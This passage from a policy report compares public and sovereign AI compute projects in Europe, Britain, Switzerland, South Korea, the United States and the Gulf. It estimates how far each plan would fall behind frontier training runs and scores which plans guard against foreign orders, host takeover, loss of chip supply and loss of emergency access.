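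Koreans also want their own models for reasons unrelated to hardware. Yew and colleagues describe the reaction when GPT-4 stated that the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, was in dispute. The Korean government denies that any dispute exists, and the answer encouraged efforts to build Korean models that present the national position. A domestic model could protect users from a foreign company's judgement about Korean history, but it could also make it easier for a Korean government to impose its own. Switzerland's publication of its data and methods offers some protection against such government control that a purely national alternative would lack.

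### Public compute inside the United States

The United States, the leading AI state, also has public compute programmes, but orders from a foreign government are not the problem they address. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. It gives American researchers and teachers time on government supercomputers, along with cloud credits, models and other help donated by companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. An official task force had recommended a much larger programme, costing $2.6 billion over six years.

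NAIRR can make academics less dependent on a few companies. A university team with its own allocation can train a model to study its flaws, or check a developer's safety claims, without asking that developer for computing time. The benefit is smaller when a technology company donates the time, because it may later stop doing so.

It offers little protection against a faction that controls the federal government, because federal agencies run the programme and own many of its machines. That faction could close the resource, cancel projects it disliked, or take the machines for its own use. Foreign researchers would have even less claim to them.

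California's version, CalCompute, would be under state control. A state law of September 2025 created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report by January 2027. The plan depended on the legislature providing money. State officials do not answer to the president and could sue if federal agencies tried to take over the cluster. That independence could help in the early stages of an attempted capture, while courts still worked. But federal export controls apply in California too, so a South Korean ministry would be no safer relying on a server there than on one in another state.

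## Gulf data centres built on American terms

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money, land and cheap energy, and their governments can commit all three quickly. Neither has a leading AI developer or makes advanced chips, so both have invited American companies to build with them. The UAE's largest project, a campus near Abu Dhabi, would draw five gigawatts (GW) of power, about a thousand times as much as Britain's Isambard-AI. The machines would be in the UAE, but the US government would decide who could buy them, and American companies would run many of them.

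### How much exists

The UAE-US AI Campus is a planned 5 GW data centre project that the two governments announced when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Everything beyond that phase is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

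Reports also disagree on the price. In *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, Cabral (2026) applies the minister's figure of more than $30 billion to all 5 GW, while Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. Reuters' figure is more plausible because the EU expects to pay a similar price per gigawatt for its gigafactories.

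Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is HUMAIN, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators to the two companies. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says this was enough to fill a 100 MW data centre in each country, each with a fiftieth of the planned Emirati campus's capacity.

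| | UAE-US AI Campus | HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | 600,000 accelerators over three years |
| Authorised in November 2025 | Accelerators for about 100 MW | Accelerators for about 100 MW |
| Built | Two 100 MW buildings enclosed by August 2026, with equipment going in | Unclear |
| Operating | None by late October 2026 | Some accelerators, reportedly serving government departments |

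Khazna Data Centers, which is building the Emirati site, said in August that it would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). If it does, the first 200 MW will open years before a large EU gigafactory and exceed the minimum power for one at full size.

HUMAIN is harder to assess. It planned to open data centres with American chips in early 2026, according to AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf Arab states. It had received at least some Blackwells by the end of 2025. But Just Security reports that HUMAIN's executives gave few specifics when they described their expansion on a Saudi podcast in May.

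### What each side brings

G42 is paying for the Stargate cluster, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. State-backed companies are building the power supply. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, nearly three times what all the UAE's data centres used in 2025. The full campus would use 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of the country's 2025 consumption. A $6.1 billion solar and battery project should deliver one gigawatt day and night from 2027, and a new gas-fired plant will add another gigawatt for data centres.

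The UAE also promised to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China, Reuters reports. G42 had begun cutting its Chinese ties in 2024, when Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion and took a seat on the board. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* says the conditions of that deal included ending partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology companies. The Biden administration supported the deal, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, while tightening the controls that made American approval valuable.

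Saudi Arabia gave up less. It accepted security and reporting requirements for its chips but kept Huawei's equipment in its mobile network, and HUMAIN has unveiled a model built on the platform of the Chinese developer MiniMax.

In return, the United States supplies chips and permission to use them. It was slow to grant permission even after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, because older rules still required a licence for every sale. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the November exports only after pressing the UAE to make the investments it had promised. By July 2026 G42, which had once sought 100,000 accelerators a year, had received a first batch of unknown size.

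On 10 July, ten days after lifting its order against Anthropic, Commerce made buying much easier. Its new rule, which appears in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets the following buyers receive advanced accelerators without individual licences:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and their subsidiaries
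- G42 and a related company, Core42, until 6 April 2027, when their approval lapses unless they have become American companies or Commerce renews it

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, even to take over chips already in the country. The rule sets no limit on how many accelerators the approved buyers may import, so the campus has had no fixed licensed capacity since July.

When the partners announced Stargate UAE, they said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The BBC says the cluster is for OpenAI and other American firms. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says it will have the capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The UAE's ambassador to Washington says the campus could serve roughly half the world's population, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction'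 in UAE* (2026).

None of these statements guarantees the Emirati state a share of machine time of the kind EU governments would have in a gigafactory. A ministry that uses OpenAI's models is a customer, and a letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic could end its service even if the accelerators were nearby.

American operators are also subject to American courts. Under the US CLOUD Act, investigators can demand records from a company headquartered in the United States wherever it stores them. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that these records can include a log of every question a ministry has asked an AI model. If a ministry used AI to plan for emergencies, the log would show investigators which ones.

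### Leverage or veto

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* calls the Gulf states' relationship with the United States "asymmetric interdependence". The Gulf states need American technology, but American companies need somewhere to build. In the United States, projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 GW are waiting to connect to the grid, and some AI campuses can wait years. A government that can provide a gigawatt of electricity therefore has bargaining power, and Washington would hurt its own companies by shutting down their site.

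The July rule is the best evidence for this view. The UAE got almost everything it had asked for, and Just Security finds no new Emirati commitments on security and no visible concessions on China. The rule also weakened an existing American safeguard, the licence conditions Washington had used to limit Chinese customers' remote use of data centres in the UAE.

But Washington may have had other reasons to be generous. The UAE had supported the US in the war with Iran that began in February. Just Security also points to financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner, including a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture. If the concession came from gratitude or personal ties, a new president could have little reason to honour it.

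The Gulf's advantage in speed may also be small. According to estimates in a Just Security analysis, it took about 22 months to connect a 100 MW data centre in the UAE before the war, against two years in the United States. In the same analysis, a data centre in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States under fairly mild assumptions: a six-month delay, 10 per cent higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment each year.

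In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Iran said it had attacked cloud facilities because they supported military operations. The UAE's partnership with the United States thus gave it access to chips but also gave Iran a reason to bomb them. Anyone relying on Stargate UAE as a reserve would face wrong-way risk, because a war involving the United States could both increase the need for its machines and destroy them.

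According to Reuters' sources, the UAE is now likely to spread the rest of the campus over several sites, with some facilities underground and air defences around them. That would make the machines harder to destroy, but also harder to link for one large training run.

The argument that Washington has a veto depends on how easily it could reverse the July rule. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that the whole arrangement is administrative, so the United States can revise it quickly at any time. The Commerce Department issued the rule without public notice or comment and could withdraw it the same way.

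The effect of a withdrawal would depend on who runs the machines. An order to OpenAI and Oracle could, within hours, close the data halls they operate. An order to Nvidia would stop new accelerators and perhaps parts and software support, but machines owned by G42 and run by its engineers could keep working until they wore out. Those machines could run models such as K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university built on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This would give the UAE a fallback, though not frontier capability.

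The April 2027 deadline could remove much of that protection. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company, owned mostly by American investors. This would secure its chip supply for as long as Washington remained friendly, but it would also give the US government legal authority over G42, the owner of the machines that an American order to OpenAI could not stop.

The UAE could avoid this by having government agencies buy accelerators directly, since the agencies' approval has no expiry date. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has also invested in the French developer Mistral, and the UAE has committed tens of billions of dollars to data centres in France, although the ambassador said in May, "We are not hedging". The French data centres may provide an alternative to American operators, but probably not to American chips.

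Saudi Arabia and the UAE would have more leverage if they negotiated together, as oil producers sometimes do. Instead, they are building competing sites, and Saudi Arabia will probably ask for the same treatment the UAE received, according to Just Security.

The evidence suggests that the Gulf states can influence when Washington grants approval and what it asks in return, but they have little protection if it withdraws that approval. Under capture, they could lose even that influence.

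### When the host is the danger

If the UAE did free its data centres from American control, its own rulers would control them instead. The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, and Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. Voters cannot remove the head of government in either country. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. In Britain or Switzerland, by contrast, a government that wanted to misuse a public supercomputer would first have to take it over from a university or research centre.

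Zalayat (2026) writes in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* that Gulf states hope AI will bring regime stability as well as growth and global power. According to CSIS, surveillance systems in Abu Dhabi (Falcon Eye) and Dubai (Oyoon) already analyse images from thousands of cameras to recognise faces and interpret behaviour. Police use them for work ranging from traffic offences to national security. CSIS warns that such tools could further restrict political debate in states that punish dissent severely.

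A ruler can watch camera feeds and read messages without a frontier training cluster, because these are inference tasks that existing models can do on a modest number of accelerators. Public compute can therefore help a government entrench itself long before the compute is sufficient to train a leading model. This entrenchment would not be capture unless the ruler also controlled frontier AI.

Forethought's scenario of a loyal AI workforce would require far more capable systems than today's. The UAE's reliance on foreign workers may also be an obstacle, since by one estimate only about 15 per cent of the country's AI specialists were educated there. Many foreign workers could leave or refuse to help, although a ruler with sufficiently capable AI would need fewer of them.

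American involvement provides some restraint. OpenAI or Oracle could refuse to let the security services use a model to hunt for dissidents, and Washington could withhold chips if the services did so. But the bargain has mainly concerned China and the theft of technology, not the treatment of residents. The July rule also loosened controls on other goods. Squire Patton Boggs notes that, on its face, the rule makes Emirati government bodies eligible for a licence exception covering intrusion software and network surveillance tools, a change that Commerce did not highlight.

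The UAE's most independent option is for its armed forces to buy accelerators directly and have their own engineers run open models, because no American operator could then switch the systems off. It is also the most dangerous option for the country's residents, because no company, court or foreign partner could refuse an improper order.

Other countries may come to depend on these hosts too. The UAE has announced $1 billion for AI infrastructure and services in Africa, and its AI minister wants to help other nations with sovereign AI. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have also proposed "digital embassies", which would let a foreign government keep data and systems in a Gulf data centre under that foreign government's laws. The arrangement resembles CERN's agreement with its hosts, but the data centre's machines would be far more useful than CERN's to a government that seized them. A Kenyan ministry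 with a digital embassy in Abu Dhabi would need the UAE to respect the agreement and the United States to keep supplying the chips.

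## Whether any plan could reach frontier scale

Of the projects described so far, only the campus near Abu Dhabi is likely to match the largest American sites in the next few years, and OpenAI will be its main user. The public machines and shared European projects are far smaller, and the frontier will have moved a long way in the years they take to build.

### How fast the frontier moves

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in mid-2025), took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There is no reliable public estimate for the closed models of 2026, such as Claude Mythos 5. If training compute has grown three- to fivefold a year since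 Grok 4, the leading run of mid-2026 took 1.5 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Data centres are easier to measure than training runs, because satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. In September 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest by power and could supply about 946 MW to its computing hardware. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had passed it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About one in five of these power estimates is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

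The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, though Epoch AI finds that errors in the data could put the true rate between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed alone, while the EU also gives credit for 4-bit speed. A gigafactory that barely met the EU's minimum with new chips would therefore look smaller beside Colossus 2 on Epoch's measure than its official score suggests.

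### What a gigafactory could train

To find the size of a training run, multiply the number of accelerators by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer had a whole gigafactory of 100,000 accelerators for 100 days. Each can do 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that:

100,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 = 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

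That is about one and a half times Grok 4's total. If governments had only their maximum share of the machines, 34 per cent, for the same 100 days, they could perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or about half of Grok 4's total.

These assumptions are generous. They use the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's B200, a recent accelerator, but the EU's minimum is 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second in the same format, so 100,000 of them would produce only 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The Swiss team that trained Apertus averaged only about 21 per cent of its chips' top 16-bit speed, counting interruptions. That rate would roughly halve the result again.

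Faster chips would raise the figure. If each of the 100,000 accelerators were twice as fast as a B200, and the developer doubled the speed again by training with 8-bit numbers, the run would reach 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. But a site with that many such chips would be over four times the minimum size and need far more money and power.

A gigafactory might open at the end of 2028, three and a half years after Grok 4. If training runs grew fivefold a year throughout, the leading run would by then take

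5 × 10^26 × 5^3.5 = 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP,

about 180 times as much as the whole gigafactory could do in 100 days. With threefold growth, it would take 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 30 times as much.

The lower figure is easier to believe. Even with 8-bit numbers, completing 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days would take about 20 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimates is about as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025. On the same assumptions, Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, could complete 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is close to the threefold projection. A company could go further by training for longer or linking several sites, but it would need many sites to reach the higher figure.

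At either growth rate, the frontier passed 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2025, so the gigafactory would open about three years behind. It could be further behind, because it may not reach its full size until late 2029.

### The other plans against the same target

The same calculation works for the other plans that specify a number of chips. The last two columns show how many times larger the leading training run would be at the end of 2028.

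| Project | Accelerators | FLOP in 100 days | Frontier with threefold growth | Frontier with fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA | 6,000 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 500 times | 3,000 times |
| Governments' share of a gigafactory | 34,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 90 times | 530 times |
| Whole gigafactory | 100,000 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 30 times | 180 times |
| CERN for AI | 400,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 7.5 times | 45 times |
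| Leicht's joint laboratory | 3 million | 2.3 × 10^28 | Equal | 6 times |

EUROPA's row slightly understates its position, since the consortium reportedly has its chips already and need not wait until 2028. EUROPA would still be 55 to 120 times too small to match the frontier projected for the end of 2026. If its chips are H100s rather than B200s, it could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what Belfield estimates was used to train GPT-4.

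The CERN for AI's 200,000 superchips would contain 400,000 accelerators, equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, so Juijn and colleagues came fairly close in forecasting what the leaders would have in 2026. Their laboratory would have been competitive if governments had built it at once. By the end of 2028 it would be well behind the leaders, and if ten research programmes shared it equally, each could do only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

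Leicht's guess of 3 million accelerators is the only one that reaches the target, and it does so only if growth slows to threefold and all the accelerators arrive by the end of 2028. He allowed four years from the start of work, and no government has started.

Stargate UAE may reach frontier scale without any such project. Epoch AI projects that it will have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million in January 2028, more than half of Hyperion's capacity at that date. In Europe, too, the largest sites may be private. Epoch AI also projects that a campus at Sines in Portugal, which Microsoft uses, will grow to 470,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027. The campus would then have nearly five times the minimum for a large gigafactory, over a year before the first gigafactory is likely to open.

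### Every case side by side

The table shows where each case stood in late 2026, with Colossus 2 for comparison. A dash means the figure is undecided or unavailable.

| Case | Chips | Power | Money | Opening | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | About 24,000 H100-equivalents in JUPITER, the benchmark machine | — | €2.6 billion for 19 factories | In stages | JUPITER operating |
| Large EU gigafactories (up to 3) | 40,000, then 100,000 H100-equivalents each | 150 MW each | At least €4–5 billion each | Late 2028, full size late 2029 | Tender open |
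| Medium EU gigafactories (up to 4) | 25,000, then 75,000 H100-equivalents each | 120 MW each | At least €4–5 billion each | Late 2028, full size late 2029 | Tender open |
| EUROPA | About 6,000 | — | — | — | Reportedly has its cluster |
| CERN for AI | 400,000 | 470 MW | €30–35 billion over three years | — | Proposal |
| MAGIC, MacAskill's and Belfield's projects | — | — | — | — | Proposals |
| ECFR's capability club | Members' existing and planned machines | — | — | — | Proposal |
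| Leicht's joint laboratory | 3 million | — | $500 billion over four years | — | Essay |
| EFAI | Equivalent to 11,400 running all year | — | Over €1 billion in its first phase | Spring 2027 | Launched, sites unnamed |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | Under 5 MW | £225 million | July 2025 | Operating |
| Britain's expanded AI Research Resource | Equivalent to 109,000 of Isambard-AI's | — | Over £1 billion | By 2030 | Planned, on several sites |
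| Alps, Switzerland | Over 10,000 | — | — | Open | Operating |
| Canada's new public supercomputer | — | — | Up to C$705 million | — | Not built |
| South Korea's government-led projects | About 50,000 | — | — | — | Announced |
| NAIRR, United States | Existing and donated machines | — | $2.6 billion recommended | January 2024 | Began as a pilot |
| CalCompute, California | — | — | — | — | Planning |
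| Stargate UAE | 250,000, then 2 million H100-equivalents | 1 GW | About $30 billion | From December 2026 | Under construction |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | 600,000 planned | Chips for 100 MW authorised | — | In stages | Some reportedly operating |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 946 MW | $58 billion when complete | Expansion due in 2027 | Operating |

Almost every system already operating outside the Gulf is a research machine with thousands or tens of thousands of chips. The projects with hundreds of thousands of chips are either unfunded proposals or commercial sites.

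World totals show a similar imbalance. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of about 90 per cent for the two countries measures control of capacity, not its location. The EU hosts only about 5 per cent, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI data centres in Europe*.

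New construction may not raise Europe's share of global compute for long. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future with AI, predicts that European capacity will grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. Europe's share would rise to 8 per cent in 2028, then fall back to slightly above 5 per cent as other regions built faster. Even this growth depends on companies completing most of the projects they have announced.

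China's experience shows how hard it is to build at this scale without American chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, takes 170 MW and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 should cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent when complete, based on estimates by Epoch AI (2026). A middle power that bought Huawei's chips to escape American orders would pay far more for the same computing power and depend on China instead. It might also struggle to get enough chips, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

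### What the leaders spend

The EU hopes its gigafactory programme will attract about €30 billion, two thirds of it private. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 alone, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...*, by the technology site Tom's Hardware. At $1.17 to the euro, the European total would be about 5 per cent of that, spread over several years. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the companies' budgets also cover warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services.

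Comparing single projects avoids that problem. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site in the United States cost about $35 billion, and Europe hopes to build seven gigafactories for roughly the same amount. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, it would spend more than the gigafactory programme's whole budget in a year. Leicht's $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what the four companies planned.

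A government would also have to spend more on chips every year to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. To match a frontier site that grows 3.3-fold a year, a government would have to multiply its chip spending by about 2.2 (3.3 ÷ 1.49) every year. A programme that bought €4 billion of chips in its first year would need to buy about €43 billion in its fourth. No government in the table has promised anything like that. A state that spent €4 billion every year would get a better machine each time but still fall further behind the frontier.

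### What a training run needs besides chips

Companies run many experiments before they commit to a large model. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explaining that a developer wants to be sure its algorithm is right before it pays for the full run. A March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on computing for R&D.

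Experiments would quickly use up a gigafactory's public share. Governments' 34 per cent equals 124 days a year on the whole machine, and the first contracts would leave about 74 of those days for research and development. If experiments took half of that time, the final run could last 37 days and reach 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The experiments and the run together would leave nothing for any other researcher in Europe that year, even if the operator agreed to clear the machine of paying customers.

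The team would also need a great deal of text. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens for every parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a run of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP would suit a model with about 2.5 trillion parameters, trained on about 51 trillion tokens. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its team left out pages whose owners objected. A public laboratory that followed the same policy would have to find over three times as much usable text, or train repeatedly on what it had.

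Reaching frontier scale also takes skilled people. Reddel and Pataki cite a study that found 55 per cent of top AI talent in the United States and Britain alone. They point out that the two countries' AI safety institutes recruited prominent researchers, such as Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who could attract others. That is encouraging, but those institutes mainly needed people to study models. A frontier project also needs engineers who have kept tens of thousands of accelerators working together for months. Reddel and Pataki expect that Europe would have to hire them from industry.

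Europe also builds slowly. Companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years, according to Epoch AI, but the Centre for Future Generations says permits alone take more than 24 months in most EU countries and often more than 48. It proposes special zones with approval within 180 days and at least 200 MW of initial power. If the frontier grows threefold a year, saving 18 months on permits would let construction start before the frontier grew another fivefold. That may help most European projects more than a larger subsidy would.

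### Could the gap be smaller?

Growth in training compute might slow. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Fivefold annual growth would then become roughly threefold. Chip supply also limits growth. The capacity that manufacturers add each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. The leaders can outpace supply for a while, but not indefinitely, by taking a larger share of the world's machines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of them at the end of 2025.

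Even if the largest training runs had grown only 2.2-fold a year since Grok 4, the leading run would be ten times larger than that of a gigafactory that opened in 2028. The two would be equal only if growth had fallen to about 13 per cent a year in mid-2025. A slowdown would be more help to projects that open in the 2030s. Europe 2031 expects the world's AI capacity to grow only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of limits on the supply of chip-making machines. If growth in the largest training runs slowed to the same rate, they would become only 1.6 times larger in the two years a government might take to build a site, compared with nine times larger at threefold growth.

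A public laboratory could also train for longer than 100 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a soft upper limit. A year-long run would raise the gigafactory's total to 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, but the compute used in frontier runs would grow in the meantime. If it tripled each year, the gap would shrink only from 30-fold to 25-fold, and if it grew fivefold each year, the gap would widen.

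Linking all seven gigafactories would provide more compute. At their minimum size they would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, which could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit precision. The threefold projection for the end of 2028 is 11 times that. Epoch AI notes that developers have trained models across linked campuses, though only below frontier scale. EuroHPC JU allows a single gigafactory to spread over several countries, so some bidders may have to solve the networking problems anyway. Getting seven operators to turn away commercial customers for the same three months would probably be harder than solving those problems.

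Better algorithms are the most promising way to make up for having less compute. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks through careful selection of its training data. Those benchmarks do not show that the two models are equally useful, and the leaders can apply the same methods on larger machines. Still, a late starter can use every improvement that others have already published.

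The estimate that algorithms halve the necessary computing power every eight months gives a rough idea of how much this helps. At that rate, a given machine achieves 2.8 times as much each year. If the leaders' computing power also triples each year, their effective computing power grows about 8.5-fold a year, and a 30-fold gap represents about 19 months. With fivefold growth, the 180-fold gap represents about two years. So the gigafactory could be three years behind in computing power but only a year and a half to two years behind in what its models could do. To stay that close, its team would need to know the best methods of the day, including any that the leading companies keep secret.

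### A model two years behind

On those assumptions, a gigafactory could train a model at the end of 2028 that is about as good as the leading models from the first half of 2027. It would probably be better than Fable 5, which foreign governments were so concerned about losing in June 2026. It would be good enough for most government work, but not for defence against attackers with the latest models.

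Frontier AI improves substantially in two years. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rises by about 14 points a year, or 28 points in two years. By comparison, only two points separated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Free models are also much closer to the frontier than that. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI later found a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. As long as companies keep releasing such models, a government that wants a capable reserve would do better to download and adapt one than to use a gigafactory's whole public share to train a weaker one from scratch. If the releases stopped, the last open model would be better than the gigafactory's at first, but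 after a year or two a country that could train its own models would start to pull ahead of one that could only run old ones.

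## Which plans guard against control by one power

A training site two years behind the frontier can still serve as a reserve if it keeps running for the people a controlling power wants to exclude. The table applies the four tests other than scale to each case. "Provided for" means the plan contains a specific mechanism against the danger, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Statements about sovereignty do not count as mechanisms. "Partly" means the mechanism can be bypassed in an obvious way. "Absent" means the published terms contain no mechanism, although contracts not yet signed or published might.

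| Case | Foreign orders | Host takeover | Resupply | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | Partly: an EU body buys the machines, with foreign chips | Partly: 19 factories in 16 countries | Absent: a European supply chain is only an aim | Partly: an EU body allocates the EU's share of time |
| EU gigafactories | Partly: EU-controlled coordinator, but exemptions for cloud tenants | Partly: public governance body, several host countries | Partly: choice of suppliers must address resilience, Article 12b(20) | Partly: board may write security rules, Article 12b(14) |
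| EUROPA | Partly: Italian-led consortium | Absent: no published terms | Absent: no published terms | Absent: no published terms |
| CERN for AI | Partly: owns its machines, with American chips | Partly: up to five campuses, but no shared keys | Absent: long-term hardware research only | Partly: release rules for each level of danger, none for emergencies |
| MAGIC | Partly: neutral host country | Absent: one site, no rule on who holds the weights | Absent: members could withhold chips | Absent: no voting rule |
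| MacAskill's project | Partly: half the machines outside the United States | Provided for: divided weights, shutdown switches for every founder | Partly: founders include makers of chip equipment | Partly: two-thirds vote on deployment |
| Belfield's partnership | Partly: agencies abroad could hold weights | Partly: chips that need every party's approval | Partly: chipmakers would be members | Partly: the US government decides |
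| ECFR's capability club | Absent: no rules for operators | Partly: members keep their own machines | Absent: no supply terms | Absent: exchange of machine time only |
| Leicht's joint laboratory | Partly: allied hosts, American chips | Partly: sites in several countries | Absent: bargaining power through ASML only | Absent: no emergency rules |
| EFAI | Partly: participating states own it, with AMD as a partner | Absent: sites unnamed | Absent: no supply terms | Absent: release of weights undecided |
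| Britain's AI Research Resource | Partly: university operators, American hardware | Absent: ministers control priority | Partly: roadmap promises regular replacement | Partly: roadmap foresees emergency use but ranks no users |
| Alps and Apertus, Switzerland | Partly: Swiss public operator, Nvidia chips | Partly: model, code and training data already public | Absent: no published supply terms | Partly: anyone may run the model |
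| Canada's compute strategy | Partly: public machine planned, American operator expected at Cohere's site | Absent: one host government | Absent: no supply terms | Absent: no emergency rules |
| South Korea's government-led projects | Partly: Korean cloud operators, Nvidia chips | Absent: one host government | Partly: Korean memory gives leverage | Absent: rented to researchers and start-ups |
| NAIRR, United States | Provided for: American operators and chip designers | Absent: federal agencies run it | Partly: American chip designers, Asian factories | Absent: for researchers and teachers |
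| CalCompute, California | Provided for: American operators and chip designers | Partly: state officials could sue federal agencies | Partly: American chip designers, Asian factories | Absent: rules still to come |
| Stargate UAE | Absent: OpenAI and Oracle will operate it | Partly: operators could refuse an improper order | Absent: Washington can revoke the licence waiver | Absent: no guaranteed share for the state |
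| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Partly: Saudi company, American licences | Absent: state-backed firm under an absolute monarch | Absent: a licence for every sale | Absent: no published terms |

Only the gigafactories, MacAskill's project and Belfield's partnership get at least a partial mark on every test, and none of the three exists yet. Eleven of the 18 plans have no safeguard for resupply, and eleven have none for access in an emergency.

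The three full marks are somewhat generous. NAIRR and CalCompute are protected from foreign orders because their operators and chip designers are American, but that would not help if the US government were the one seizing control. MacAskill's safeguards against a host country rely on technology that does not exist yet.

### The Sovereign AI Index

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has counted foreign partners across a much larger set of projects. Its Sovereign AI Index covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions when it was released in April 2026, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's compilers.

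CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets three conditions for including a project. A government must have backed the project with a formal document and with money or something else of value, the government must have declared a national interest in it, and the project must involve substantial computing capacity, a model or a dataset. The minimum public contribution is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. Computing capacity must be in the country or region concerned. The Index excludes the United States and China.

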